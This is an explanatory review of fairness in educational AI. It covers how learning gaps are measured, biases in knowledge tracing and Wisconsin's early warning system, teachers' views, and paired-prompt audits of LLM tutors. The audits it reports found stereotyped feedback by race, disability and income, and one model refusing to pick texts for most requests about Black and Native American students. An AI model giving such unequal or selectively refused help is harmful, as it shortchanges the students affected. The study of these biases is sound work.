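Kizilcec and Lee call it equality of impact when both groups gain the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant, and equity when the group that started behind gains more, so the gap narrows. They expect most people to find a widening gap less fair than a constant one, and some to prefer a narrowing gap to a constant one even if the overall improvement is smaller, so they treat fairness as a matter of degree. They also note that averages can mislead, since an average gain of 10 points could mean that half of a group gained 20 and the other half gained nothing.

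The patterns concern what the innovation caused, which a before-and-after comparison does not show. Suppose the disadvantaged group's score rises from 40 to 52 and the advantaged group's from 70 to 80, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 28. Without the software, ordinary teaching might have taken the groups to 50 and 73, a gap of 23. In that case the software added two points for the disadvantaged group and seven for the advantaged group, widening the gap.

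### The verdict depends on the scale

Even when the software deserves all the credit, the same results can count as a closing or a widening gap.

| Way of measuring the gain | 40 to 52 | 70 to 80 | Who gained more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12 | 10 | Disadvantaged group |
| Percentage of the starting score | 30% | 14% | Disadvantaged group |
| Share of the distance to 100 | 20% | 33% | Advantaged group |
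| Log-odds | 0.49 | 0.54 | Advantaged group |

The third row is easier to understand in terms of mistakes. The disadvantaged group's error rate fell from 60% to 48%, while the advantaged group's fell from 30% to 20%. The disadvantaged group therefore went from making twice as many mistakes as the advantaged group to making 2.4 times as many. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, are common in testing because a point is usually harder to gain near the top of a scale than in the middle.

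None of these scales is the correct one. A school can avoid part of the problem by comparing students from different groups who started with the same score. If two students both scored 40 and one now scores 52 and the other 47, the first has gained more on any scale that keeps scores in order. This comparison ignores the initial gap between the groups, so it can detect unequal teaching but cannot show whether the disadvantaged group is catching up.

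*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) reports a narrowing gap that is hard to interpret. It compared a control version of a tutor with two that adapted to the student, one using knowledge tracing and the other deep reinforcement learning. The gap between students with high and low prior knowledge shrank by 77.1% with knowledge tracing, 52.6% with reinforcement learning and 55.9% in the control condition.

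The gap between students with high and low prior knowledge halved in the control group, but this is weak evidence of equity because the students with low prior knowledge barely improved. The stronger students' average must have fallen, and the final test was much harder than the first. A gap between groups formed from a first test also tends to shrink without any teaching, since some of the high scorers were lucky that day. Better evidence of equity is that both adaptive versions helped students with high and low prior knowledge by similar amounts compared with the control, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

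### Mastery learning and slow learners

Adaptive software can also teach groups unequally because of its rule for ending practice. In mastery learning, students practise a skill until they master it, then move on, so slower students get more practice. The software uses knowledge tracing to estimate when a student has mastered the skill.

The most common version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. It has four parameters: the probability that the student knew the skill at the start, the probability $r$ of learning it at each question, the probability $g$ of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the probability $s$ of slipping, which means giving a wrong answer despite knowing it. If $p$ is the current probability that the student knows the skill, a right answer changes it to

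$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

and the chance of learning from the question then raises it to $p' + (1-p')\,r$. Practice usually stops once the probability passes 0.95.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated what happens when one such model serves students who learn at different speeds. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. They fitted a single model to a mixture of both groups and got a learning rate of 9.6%.

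If a student gets the first four questions right, the fitted model estimates a 97% probability that the student has learned the skill and ends practice. Calculated with the students' true learning rates, the probability is 99% for a fast learner but only 83% for a slow one, who is more likely to have guessed. Few slow learners get the first four right, so the average error is smaller than in this example. Doroudi and Brunskill tested several stopping rules on 5,000 simulated students of each kind. "Extra questions" are those that students answered after they had learned the skill.

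| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who never learned the skill | Fast learners who never learned it | Extra questions, slow | Extra questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fitted to everybody | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The true model for each kind of learner | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
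| Additive factor model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

With the single model, about 3% of all students move on without the skill, which is within the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 allows. But nearly all of these students are slow learners. If failures on different skills were independent, a slow learner would have a 32% chance of mastering all 20 skills in a course, compared with 94% for a fast learner. The real difference could be larger, because a student who lacks an early skill will find later ones harder.

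Adaptive practice was still much fairer than giving everybody the same number of questions. A fixed course would have needed about 46 extra questions per student to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as the single model did. Raising the mastery threshold, or asking for five right answers in a row instead of three, also shrinks the gap but gives everyone more unnecessary practice.

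Fitting a separate model to each kind of learner works only if the model describes learning correctly. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve a little with each question, as the additive factor model assumes, instead of learning the skill all at once. Bayesian knowledge tracing fitted these students badly. Because they often answered wrongly, the estimated chance of a slip was 41%, which implies that even a student who had mastered the skill would answer only 59% of questions correctly. When students reached the model's threshold for mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners 60%. With separate models the figures were 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed at 11 points. When the additive factor model was used to decide when to stop, both groups reached about 96%, but it had the advantage of matching how the simulated students learned.

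There is some evidence from real students too. Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who introduced knowledge tracing in 1994, noticed that it gave below-average students too little practice and above-average students too much. They adjusted the model to each student's error rate, but in later experiments weaker students still did worse on the final test, even though the model predicted that nearly all had mastered the material.

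Doroudi and Brunskill define an outcome as equitable if both groups reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes. They present this as a value judgement that others may reject. School time is limited, and the additive factor model gave slow learners an average of 19 questions they did not need, twice as many as it gave fast learners. This would have left slow learners less time for the next topic. Doroudi and Brunskill acknowledge that a fuller measure would count how many skills students learn as well as how thoroughly they learn them, and that simulations of a single skill cannot show this.

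### Evidence from tutoring software

*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* shows a similar averaging effect in MATHia, a maths tutor that more than 500,000 US students use. The researchers studied 8,549 students over two school years. They estimated each student's reading ability from the first few exercises and classified the lowest quarter as emerging readers.

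In 2021–2022, emerging readers answered 68.7% of questions correctly on the first attempt without a hint, and the model predicted 70.8%. Other students answered 77.6% correctly, and the model predicted 75.2%. The typical size of the error was about the same for both groups, so a test of equal accuracy would not detect a problem. But the model overestimated emerging readers and underestimated other students, which would tend to end practice slightly early for emerging readers and slightly late for the others. The pattern was the same but smaller the next year. The study did not measure when practice ended or how much the students learned.

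They also found that the model predicted lower mastery for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills, by as much as 26 percentage points for applying exponents, and they count this as bias. In a tutor, though, a lower estimate leads to more practice, which helps students who don't understand exponents but wastes the time of those who do and only misread the question. The researchers suggest modelling reading as a separate skill so that the software could tell these students apart. A standard correction, which gives some students' records more weight in training, changed almost nothing.

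Dang and colleagues found the same when they tried to use reweighting to close the gap between richer and poorer pupils in the neural networks that are replacing Bayesian models. They recommend that a person review decisions about mastery where an audit finds a problem with a skill and group. Following this recommendation requires knowing who is in the group, and 71% of the Eedi pupils had no record of whether their family was poor.

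*Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang et al., 2026) surveys other methods for making learner models fairer. Most of them try to remove the influence of a student's group, or of other biases, from the estimate of what the student knows. A better estimate should lead to better teaching decisions, but only a study that measures learning can confirm this.

### Who gains from adaptive tutoring

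Randomised trials measure learning gains more directly. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in ten Taipei high schools during a five-month Python course. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor, but the researchers randomly assigned half to a fixed sequence of practice problems and half to problems that an algorithm chose for each student. In a sample of 770 students, those given the algorithm's choices scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

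Given that average, the gap between groups could have widened, narrowed or stayed the same, so a fairness audit would also need the gain for each group. The trial compared two ways of ordering problems, so it does not show how much students gain from having a chatbot tutor.

Instead of using a single model for all students, the algorithm estimates the starting level, learning speed and highest attainable performance of each student, and updates these estimates from the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot. If it can tell when a student learns slowly, it may avoid the unequal mastery in Doroudi and Brunskill's single-model simulations, but an average gain cannot confirm this.

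The evidence on particular groups is less clear. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of US studies, found similar effects in studies aimed at English learners (0.27 standard deviations), students in poverty (0.30) and low achievers (0.27). These results are only weak evidence of a roughly constant gap, because only the effect for low achievers was statistically significant and the interval for students in poverty (−0.37 to 0.98) was wide enough to include any of the three patterns.

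Which students benefit can also change during a course. In *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), higher achievers gained early from AI-supported learning and lower achievers gained later, apparently because the lower achievers first had to build up the basics. A trial that ended halfway would have shown a widening gap. The class average would have hidden both the early advantage and the later catching up.

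These figures describe students who used the software. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) cites evidence that more engaged students and those with fewer obstacles are sometimes more likely to seek out voluntary tutoring and benefit from it. Suppose a tutor raises each user's score by 10 points, and 80% of the advantaged group use it but only 40% of the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group then gains 8 points on average and the disadvantaged group gains 4, but an audit limited to users would find equal gains.

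### An accurate early warning system and its effect on graduation

An early warning system does not teach, but it can also be judged by its effect on students, in this case how many more graduate because of it. Wisconsin's system is the best-studied example. Perdomo and colleagues found that it ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80 for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

The scores, which are predicted probabilities of graduating, were too low for almost all students, but less so for non-White students. By that measure the system was more accurate for non-White students, but it also gave them lower priority for help than White students who were equally likely to graduate. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, the score was about 0.35 for White students and about 0.6 for non-White students. Both scores are in the high-risk category, so the difference matters most when a school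 cannot help everyone in that category and starts with the lowest scores. Students with disabilities and those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch were at a similar disadvantage.

The estimated rises in on-time graduation, five points from the high-risk label and about two points (−3 to 7) from the moderate label, could each be due to chance. These estimates cover only districts whose staff looked at the scores at least once a year, so unread scores do not explain the uncertainty. They also apply only to students near the cutoffs, and students with much lower scores might have benefited more or less. Separate estimates for groups such as non-White students all fell between −2 and 12 points, a range too wide to show whether the groups benefited equally.

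The researchers then tested how much the accuracy of individual predictions mattered. They trained one model on all the state's data about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size and median income. They then compared the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's.

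The full model is better at finding future dropouts. But if the available help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it could do so whether that chance starts at 61% or 68%. Either list would contain about 7,150 of the roughly 65,000 students in each Wisconsin grade, and helping them would lead to about 360 more graduates. This assumes that the help works equally well for both lists, which nobody has tested. Students on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

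The lists also direct help to different students. The full model's list was 63% male, and the school-level model's was 52.5% male. The school-level model leaves out struggling students in successful districts, although Perdomo and colleagues expect those schools to have more staff time for them. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes."

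Equalising the error rates of Wisconsin's model would have changed which students received a label, but it would have made graduation fairer only if the label led to help that worked. The state's records could not show whether it did. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that reliably changes students' lives, since schools have several ways to identify who needs it.

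### What teachers count as unfair

Measurements of learning cannot settle which pattern of gains is fair. In *What Constitutes AI Harms and/or Unfairness?*, Karumbaiah, Yin and Brighouse (2026) asked 29 teachers about this, 14 in the United States and 15 in the Philippines. They gave the teachers six cases that vary who gains, who loses and when, which they call a fairness elicitation scaffold. The teachers imagined an AI tool that gives automatic feedback on essays and discussed each case in groups of three or four, then all together.

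| Case | Teachers' judgements |
|---|---|
| One group learns more, and the other learns as much as before | Mostly acceptable |
| One group learns more, and the other learns less than with a feasible alternative | Split |
| Everyone learns more, but one group gains more | Often acceptable for the learning itself; split when places such as college admission are at stake |
| A group learns less at first and more in the long term | Depends on how strong the evidence is |
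| Everyone learns more, and a historically disadvantaged group gains most | Mostly acceptable |
| Learning will very probably improve, with a small risk of harm to learning or of racist, sexist or xenophobic content | Split; depends on how likely and how serious the harm is |

The teachers mostly agreed with each other when nobody lost anything. They also accepted larger gains for a disadvantaged group, and several compared this to the extra resources schools already give underserved students. They disagreed when one group's gain came with a loss or risk for somebody else. Some thought an overall increase in learning justified the tool, while one objected that "we're sacrificing some students for efficiency." Some would accept a small risk of offensive content for a real benefit, and others would accept none.

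The agreement on the first case may be weaker than it looks, because the case doesn't specify which group gains. If the advantaged group gains and the other stays the same, the gap widens, and Kizilcec and Lee would rank this below all three of their patterns. One teacher described the case as "just extra support for some students", which suggests the teacher was picturing students who needed it.

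Many teachers changed their judgements when college places were at stake, because these places are positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how others do. Suppose Ana scores 62 and Ben 60, and they are competing for one place. After both use the feedback tool, Ana scores 66 and Ben 70. Ana writes better than before but loses the place she would otherwise have won. Both students benefit as learners, though unequally, but in the competition Ben gains and Ana is harmed.

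The scale problem also disappears for positional goods, because only the order of the applicants matters and every scale that preserves the order gives the same result. A school could therefore hold different tools to different standards. It could accept unequal gains from a program that teaches young children to read, as long as every group improves. Unequal gains from a program that prepares applicants for a competitive exam change who gets in, so the school would need a reason for them, such as making up for an earlier disadvantage.

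The teachers rarely applied a single rule. They compared cases and revised their views as they went, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which people test general principles against their judgements of particular cases and give up whichever seems less reliable. One teacher who had accepted unequal gains changed their mind after considering college admissions. After the workshop, the teachers agreed more strongly that AI tools can reinforce bias or unfair treatment, with no significant difference between the two countries. The study had no comparison group, and a workshop about unfairness might encourage that answer. Karumbaiah and colleagues partly recognise this when they list social desirability as a question for future work. The study had 29 volunteers, so it is better evidence of the kinds of reasons teachers give than of how common each view is.

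### Whether the system is worth having

Kizilcec and Lee assume in their three patterns that the innovation is "beneficial in general". Madaio and colleagues, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, object that much work on algorithmic fairness tacitly makes the same assumption. Distributing a harmful system equally does not make it fair. They argue that researchers should also ask whether some systems need a fundamental redesign or should not exist.

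A program that lowers every student's score by five points leaves the gap between groups unchanged, and one that holds back only the strongest students closes it, so measuring the gap can miss harm to learning. Equal error rates don't rule out harm either. Madaio and colleagues give the example of software that infers from audio, video and other data whether a student is bored or frustrated, and may then steer the student towards an emotional state that its designers consider better for learning. Even if the software were equally accurate for every group, they would still object that it enforces a narrow idea of how students should behave, in schools that already punish some groups more harshly than others.

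To simplify a diagram, Kizilcec and Lee assume that a technology benefits students. They do not claim that all educational technology works, and they acknowledge the danger of treating the status quo as fixed. A study can test the assumption by comparing the learning gains of students who used a system with those of similar students who did not. The Wisconsin study made roughly this comparison and could not rule out that the labels had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that the system was worth having. A school could ask for this evidence first, and consider how the benefits are shared only if there are any.

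This reply answers the charge that fairness research takes the benefits for granted, but it doesn't answer the objection to emotion-detecting software. A trial might find that monitoring pupils' emotions raises scores equally in every group. The school would still have to decide whether higher scores justify the monitoring, and comparing learning gains between groups doesn't help with that decision.

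## Unequal treatment by AI tutors and feedback tools

Learning gains take months to measure, and a school may want to know sooner whether an AI tutor treats its students differently. With an early warning system, the school could compare how often students in each group are flagged, but the output of a tutor built on a large language model is harder to count. If a student asks why ice floats, the tutor can give many acceptable explanations, so there is no single correct answer to use as a label. Equalised odds and predictive parity both need such a label, and even demographic parity needs a decision to compare across groups, which an explanation doesn't provide.

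An auditor can create a yes-or-no outcome by asking, for example, whether the reply gave away the answer. Someone has to decide that this is the property that matters, and people may disagree. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) note in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* that different users can reach contradictory judgements of the same output.

### Changing only the student

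Most audits use paired prompts. The auditor sends a model the same essay or question twice, changes only the description of the student, and compares the replies. The description may state the student's race, first language, disability or family income, or give only a name that people associate with one group.

The method is related to counterfactual fairness but simpler. It needs no causal model because the essay stays the same, so any consistent difference between the replies comes from the description. Keeping the essay the same also prevents the method from detecting bias that depends on how students write, such as the penalties for informal language that Jadhav and colleagues found.

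Auditors can compare many features of the replies. Readability formulas estimate a text's grade level from the length of its words and sentences. Counting words of praise and criticism shows how much of each a student receives. A second language model can judge whether the tutor gave a hint or the solution. If the tool picks from existing texts, auditors can compare the difficulty of the texts it picks.

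A gap between groups is hard to interpret when the cases are not paired. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested 11 language models on 518 cases of students with challenging behaviour. The models' open-ended replies succeeded in 43.3% of the North American cases and 50.3% of the European ones, but the two sets contain different students with different problems. The highest regional figure, 63.6% for Africa, comes from two cases. The paper advises caution when comparing groups.

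### Two bias scores

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, turned paired prompts into two summary scores. They gave models 27 student descriptions in six subgroups covering race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. In a ranking task, the model picked the most suitable of several explanations of a topic, written at three or five levels of difficulty. In a generation task, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers averaged the results of three readability formulas to get its US school grade level.

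Let $F(s)$ be the average level a model gives to students with description $s$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these averages within a subgroup of $n$ descriptions. The researchers first rescale each average:

$$Z(s) = \frac{F(s)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average distance from zero, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the distance between the two extremes:

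$$MAB = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} |Z(s)|, \qquad MDB = \max_s Z(s) - \min_s Z(s)$$

Across more than 17,000 explanations, Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) was highest for income, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) was highest for income and disability. Both were lowest for sex and gender and for race and ethnicity. No model was clearly the most biased.

As printed, however, the formulas don't reflect the size of the gap, because they divide the gap by the spread of the same few averages. Suppose a model writes for low-, middle- and high-income students at these grade levels.

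| Grade levels | Largest gap | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.0, 11.0 | 2.0 grades | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 0.2 grades | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| 9.0, 9.0, 12.0 | 3.0 grades | 0.94 | 2.12 |

A gap of a fifth of a grade scores the same as a two-grade gap, and a three-grade gap gets the lowest MDB. With three descriptions, MAB always lies between 0.82 and 0.94 unless the levels are identical. The scores can therefore mislead anyone comparing subgroups. To judge the size of a gap, readers need the means and standard deviations from before rescaling, which the paper lists separately.

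When GPT-4o picked from news articles, it gave physically disabled and neurodivergent students harder texts than it gave other students. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave disabled students simpler ones. It explained exchange rates with apples and oranges to a low-income student and with international business to a high-income one. It told a Christian student that plumbing is a way "to steward the resources God has given us." All three main models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. In the ranking task, Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose a text for more than 90% of the requests about Black and Native American students, and for under 20% of the others. The researchers left refusals out of the bias scores, although refusing some students more often is also unequal treatment.

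The study's design encouraged some of this, because the model was instructed to choose according to its "estimation of their abilities" and had only the description to go on. Weissburg and colleagues compare this to a tutor's first meeting with a student, and suggest that a tutor with more information might correct itself later.

### Feedback on essays

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, repeating the request for each essay with different descriptions of the student who wrote it. They found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each description, and measured what share of the feedback these words made up, leaving out common words and words from the essay topic.

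| Description added | Some words that became more common | Some words that became rarer | Share of feedback, without and with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9%, 8.7% |
| Hispanic | English, verb, vocabulary, family | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7%, 3.7% |
| Black | powerful, great, our, systemic | unclear, grammar, evidence | 1.0%, 2.9% |
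| Learning disability | great, let's, easier, shorter | vague, analysis, argument | 3.3%, 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced | 5.8%, 10.1% |

The word lists for racial groups come from a comparison with feedback for students described as White, and the list for unmotivated students from a comparison with feedback for motivated ones. The other two lists come from a comparison with feedback written without a student description. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were typical of this feedback, then counted them in the same feedback, so the increases in the last column were nearly certain to appear and are probably somewhat overstated. The change in subject matter is stronger evidence. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism for the same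 essays. Tan and colleagues connect this to research on human teachers, who sometimes praise minority students too much and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, which complicates any comparison of paired prompts. To account for this, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, sent 300 unchanged essays through each model a second time as a baseline. They measured how much the feedback changed using numerical representations of its meaning. Resending an essay changed the feedback by no more than chance would predict, to within 0.0003 on their distance scale. Replacing male words in an essay with female ones ("he" with "she") changed it by 0.0075 to 0.0107 more than chance in all six models. Replacing female words with male ones had no reliable effect.

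Du and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as gender bias. But some of the essays discuss a text about "Seagoing Cowboys", which the swap changed to "Seagoing Cowgirls", so the models may have been responding partly to the mismatch between essay and source. In a second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and described the author as either John from an all-boys school or Emily from an all-girls school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B changed with the description, while feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not. The distances show that feedback changed, but not whether it got worse for anyone. In a sample of GPT-4o mini's feedback, John received slightly more phrases that left choices to the writer (28 per 100 words, against 27.1 for Emily).

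### Tutors and teacher assistants

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors in conversations with a simulated student, using about 1,900 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The same separate language model always played the student, so only the description of the student given to the tutor varied. A third model judged every turn, checking whether the tutor spotted the mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested something the student could do next and corrected in a suitable tone. Its judgements agreed with human annotators' 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the measure.

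For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's, ranked the differences by size, and added up the ranks that favoured each group ($W^+$ and $W^-$). The effect size is

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

The measure is 0 when the differences balance out and 1 or −1 when they all favour one group. Zhao and colleagues count an absolute value of 0.10 as meaningful. The largest gaps were in physics, between students described as native and non-native speakers of English (0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini). Gaps by gender and income were smaller. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, showed almost no gap when given descriptions of students but reached 0.21 when given only names that signalled gender and ethnicity, so an audit that uses only one kind of cue can miss a problem.

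Zhao and colleagues also compared a model before and after training meant to make it a better tutor. In physics, the training narrowed the gap in tone from 0.29 to 0.16 but widened the gap in recognising mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21.

These figures are averages of absolute values, so they do not show which group got the better tutoring, and chance inflates them as it inflates ABROCA. GPT-5 mini tutored on only 150 physics questions. With so few questions, an unbiased tutor would average about 0.08 by chance, and more than 0.1 if it behaved identically on two-thirds of them. The largest gaps are well above this level, but a value just over 0.10 is weak evidence of bias. Zhao and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the individual comparisons, which are a better guide than the averages.

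Tools for teachers can also treat students unequally. In August 2025, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for children, assessed four AI teacher assistants (*AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures*, 2025). According to Education Week (2025), it asked the tools from Google Gemini and MagicSchool for plans to deal with a disruptive student, changing only whether the name sounded male or female, Black or white. Students with white-sounding names got strategies for calming the situation, while those with Black-sounding names got "immediate" responses, according to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*. The companies said they could not reproduce the results.

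EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025) reports that each reply looked harmless alone, and the pattern appeared only when the testers compared a large number of them. A teacher who asks for one plan for one student therefore cannot notice it. The usual safeguard of reviewing each output individually would catch offensive content but would not reveal unequal treatment. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate behaviour plans or special education plans with these tools.

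### Which models these results cover

| Audit | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Weissburg and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, Llama 3 8B |
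| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B |

The newest models in the table, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. None of the four audits covers a model released in 2026, so it would be risky to guess how newer models behave. Du and colleagues' measure of the reaction to a stated gender fell from 0.62 for GPT-4o mini to 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, but the reaction to swapped words inside the essay hardly changed (0.28 and 0.26). Jadhav and colleagues cite work on student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model.

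A company can also replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, and an audit done before the replacement no longer applies. The developers of LiveHint AI, a tutoring chatbot, worked with university researchers to run it on several underlying models. They added phrases such as "I am Spanish" to simulated students' messages, rewrote the messages in Indian English, or inserted typos and slang. They report in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025) that the models responded differently.

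### Good teaching or a stereotype

A lender has no good reason to change a decision after learning an applicant's race, so if two applications differ only in race, any difference in the decisions is evidence of discrimination. But a tutor is supposed to respond to the learner. Weissburg and colleagues define bias as any difference in treatment based on a protected characteristic, and Du and colleagues expect an unbiased model to give the same feedback whatever the gender. That is a reasonable standard for gender, but for disability a model could meet it by giving a blind student the same diagram-dependent explanation it gives a sighted student.

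If a student is described as an English learner, a formal designation in US schools for pupils who need language support, a tutor that explains photosynthesis in shorter sentences and defines "absorb" is responding to a need stated in the description. This looks like good teaching, provided that the student still learns the same biology. Tan and colleagues' models already had the student's essay, including any errors in it, but the description led them to write more about verbs and spelling and less about evidence and reasoning. An English learner with a weak argument therefore got less help with the argument. A teacher might defend this for a student whose grammar makes the essay unreadable, but that would be clear from the essay without any description.

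Describing the author of the same essay only as Hispanic moved the feedback in the same direction, even though that description contains no information about the student's English. Seven words appear in both lists of typical words: "formal", "language", "English", "vocabulary", "verb", "sound" and "remember".

Describing a student as Hispanic gives a model only weak evidence that the student needs language help, even though Hispanic students in the US are more likely than White students to be English learners. The full page of English the student wrote, which the model also had, is much better evidence. Yet Tan and colleagues found that the description often affected the feedback about ten times as much as the real characteristics of the student and the essay. A statistically sensible tutor would give them roughly the opposite weights. A fluent Hispanic student who gets grammar drills also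 misses the comments on reasoning that a White classmate receives.

The simplest way to distinguish adaptation from stereotyping is to vary need and identity separately. An auditor could send a tutor the same essay with four student descriptions, combining Hispanic or White with a high or low score on an English test. If the tutor adapts to need, its feedback should change with the score but not with ethnicity. If feedback differed by ethnicity only when the score was missing, the model was using ethnicity as a stand-in for English proficiency, and the school could reduce the harm by supplying scores. If the difference persisted among students with high scores, better information about the student would not fix it.

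The auditor should also check whether the adapted reply simplifies only the wording, which removes an obstacle, or also the ideas, which lowers the expectation. Experienced teachers could judge this by reading the essay, the student's documented needs and both replies, without knowing the student's ethnicity. If they preferred the adapted reply for students with the need and the ordinary one for everyone else, their preference would support the adaptation without relying on the model's own guess.

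Removing all personal details from prompts would not fully resolve concerns about unequal treatment. Tan and colleagues point out that learning platforms may pass student records to the model automatically, and that models can infer identity from names and writing style. They also argue that some adjustment to the student may be better than none, provided that the tool's makers disclose it and take responsibility for it.

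### Defining the harm before the number

Truong and colleagues argue that many fairness scores for generative AI fail because their designers started counting too early. They divide measurement into four steps, drawn from earlier work in which Chouldechova took part:

1. **Contextualise.** State what to measure, in which outputs and for which population.
2. **Systematise.** Turn the vague idea of unfairness into an explicit definition.
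3. **Operationalise.** Choose a procedure for labelling and scoring outputs.
4. **Apply.** Run the procedure on data.

They find that designers often skip the second step, which is where three questions belong. What is the harm or benefit? Which differences between people justify different treatment? And which differences should not matter? They call the second kind of factor "morally decisive" and the third "morally arbitrary". A system is fair if, for any two groups $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in arbitrary factors, and any level $d$ of the decisive ones, the benefit $b$ has the same distribution:

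$$P(b \mid s, d) = P(b \mid s', d)$$

This has the same form as equalised odds, with the benefit in place of the prediction and the justified difference in place of the label. The standard definition can be applied to generated text, but only once someone has specified the benefit and the justified difference, which the text does not include.

A school might apply these steps to essay feedback. To measure how often its eighth-graders miss out on help with their reasoning, it defines the harm as feedback that never mentions a flaw in the student's argument. The quality of the argument justifies different comments and a documented language need justifies different wording, but race doesn't justify a difference in either. The school then has teachers mark the flaws in a few hundred essays, submits each essay with varied descriptions of the student, and counts how often the feedback omits a marked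 flaw. Truong and colleagues add that the acceptable gap depends on the setting, since an error rate that is tolerable in a general assistant may be serious elsewhere.

By this standard, Weissburg and colleagues skipped a step, because their scores count every departure from a subgroup's average as bias, whether or not it helps the student. Tan and colleagues did better. They adapted Marked Personas, a method that Truong and colleagues criticise for assuming that all groups warrant equal treatment and for setting no threshold. The adaptation still has no threshold, but Tan and colleagues read the words in context and asked how each affected the teaching.

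Truong and colleagues say that the framework does not determine which factors are decisive, and they want the people affected to take part in that choice. The framework lets two people who disagree about an audit find out whether they disagree about the harm, the justification or the arithmetic.

### Whether different text means different learning

None of these audits measured what students learned. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the student, and they warn that simulated students make different errors from real ones and differ in how long they persist and when they ask for help. Tan and colleagues used real essays, but no student revised one. The evidence for an effect on learning comes from older research on human teachers, which suggests that low expectations can lower students' results. Low expectations from software could plausibly do the same, but the effect might be weaker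 if students care less about feedback from software, or stronger if they receive far more of it.

Ratings of text can also disagree with measures of learning. Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, compared two tutors that both used GPT-4o mini. One followed fixed rules, such as giving no hint before the student has tried, and the other let the model decide how to respond. Six experts compared 24 pairs of dialogues and preferred the rule-based tutor in 132 of 144 judgements. Yet in 2,400 simulations, estimated mastery rose by 0.40 with the rule-based tutor and by 0.70 with the other, which gave 6.8 hints per dialogue compared with 0.44. Kadir considers the larger gain an illusion created by too much help. That may be right, but both gains come from a knowledge tracing formula applied to simulated students, so they cannot show whether it is.

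If an audit found that a tutor gives away more answers to low-income students, Kadir's experts would probably say that these students are worse off, while the simulated mastery estimates would be higher for them than for other students. Only the students' later work without the tutor could show which is right.

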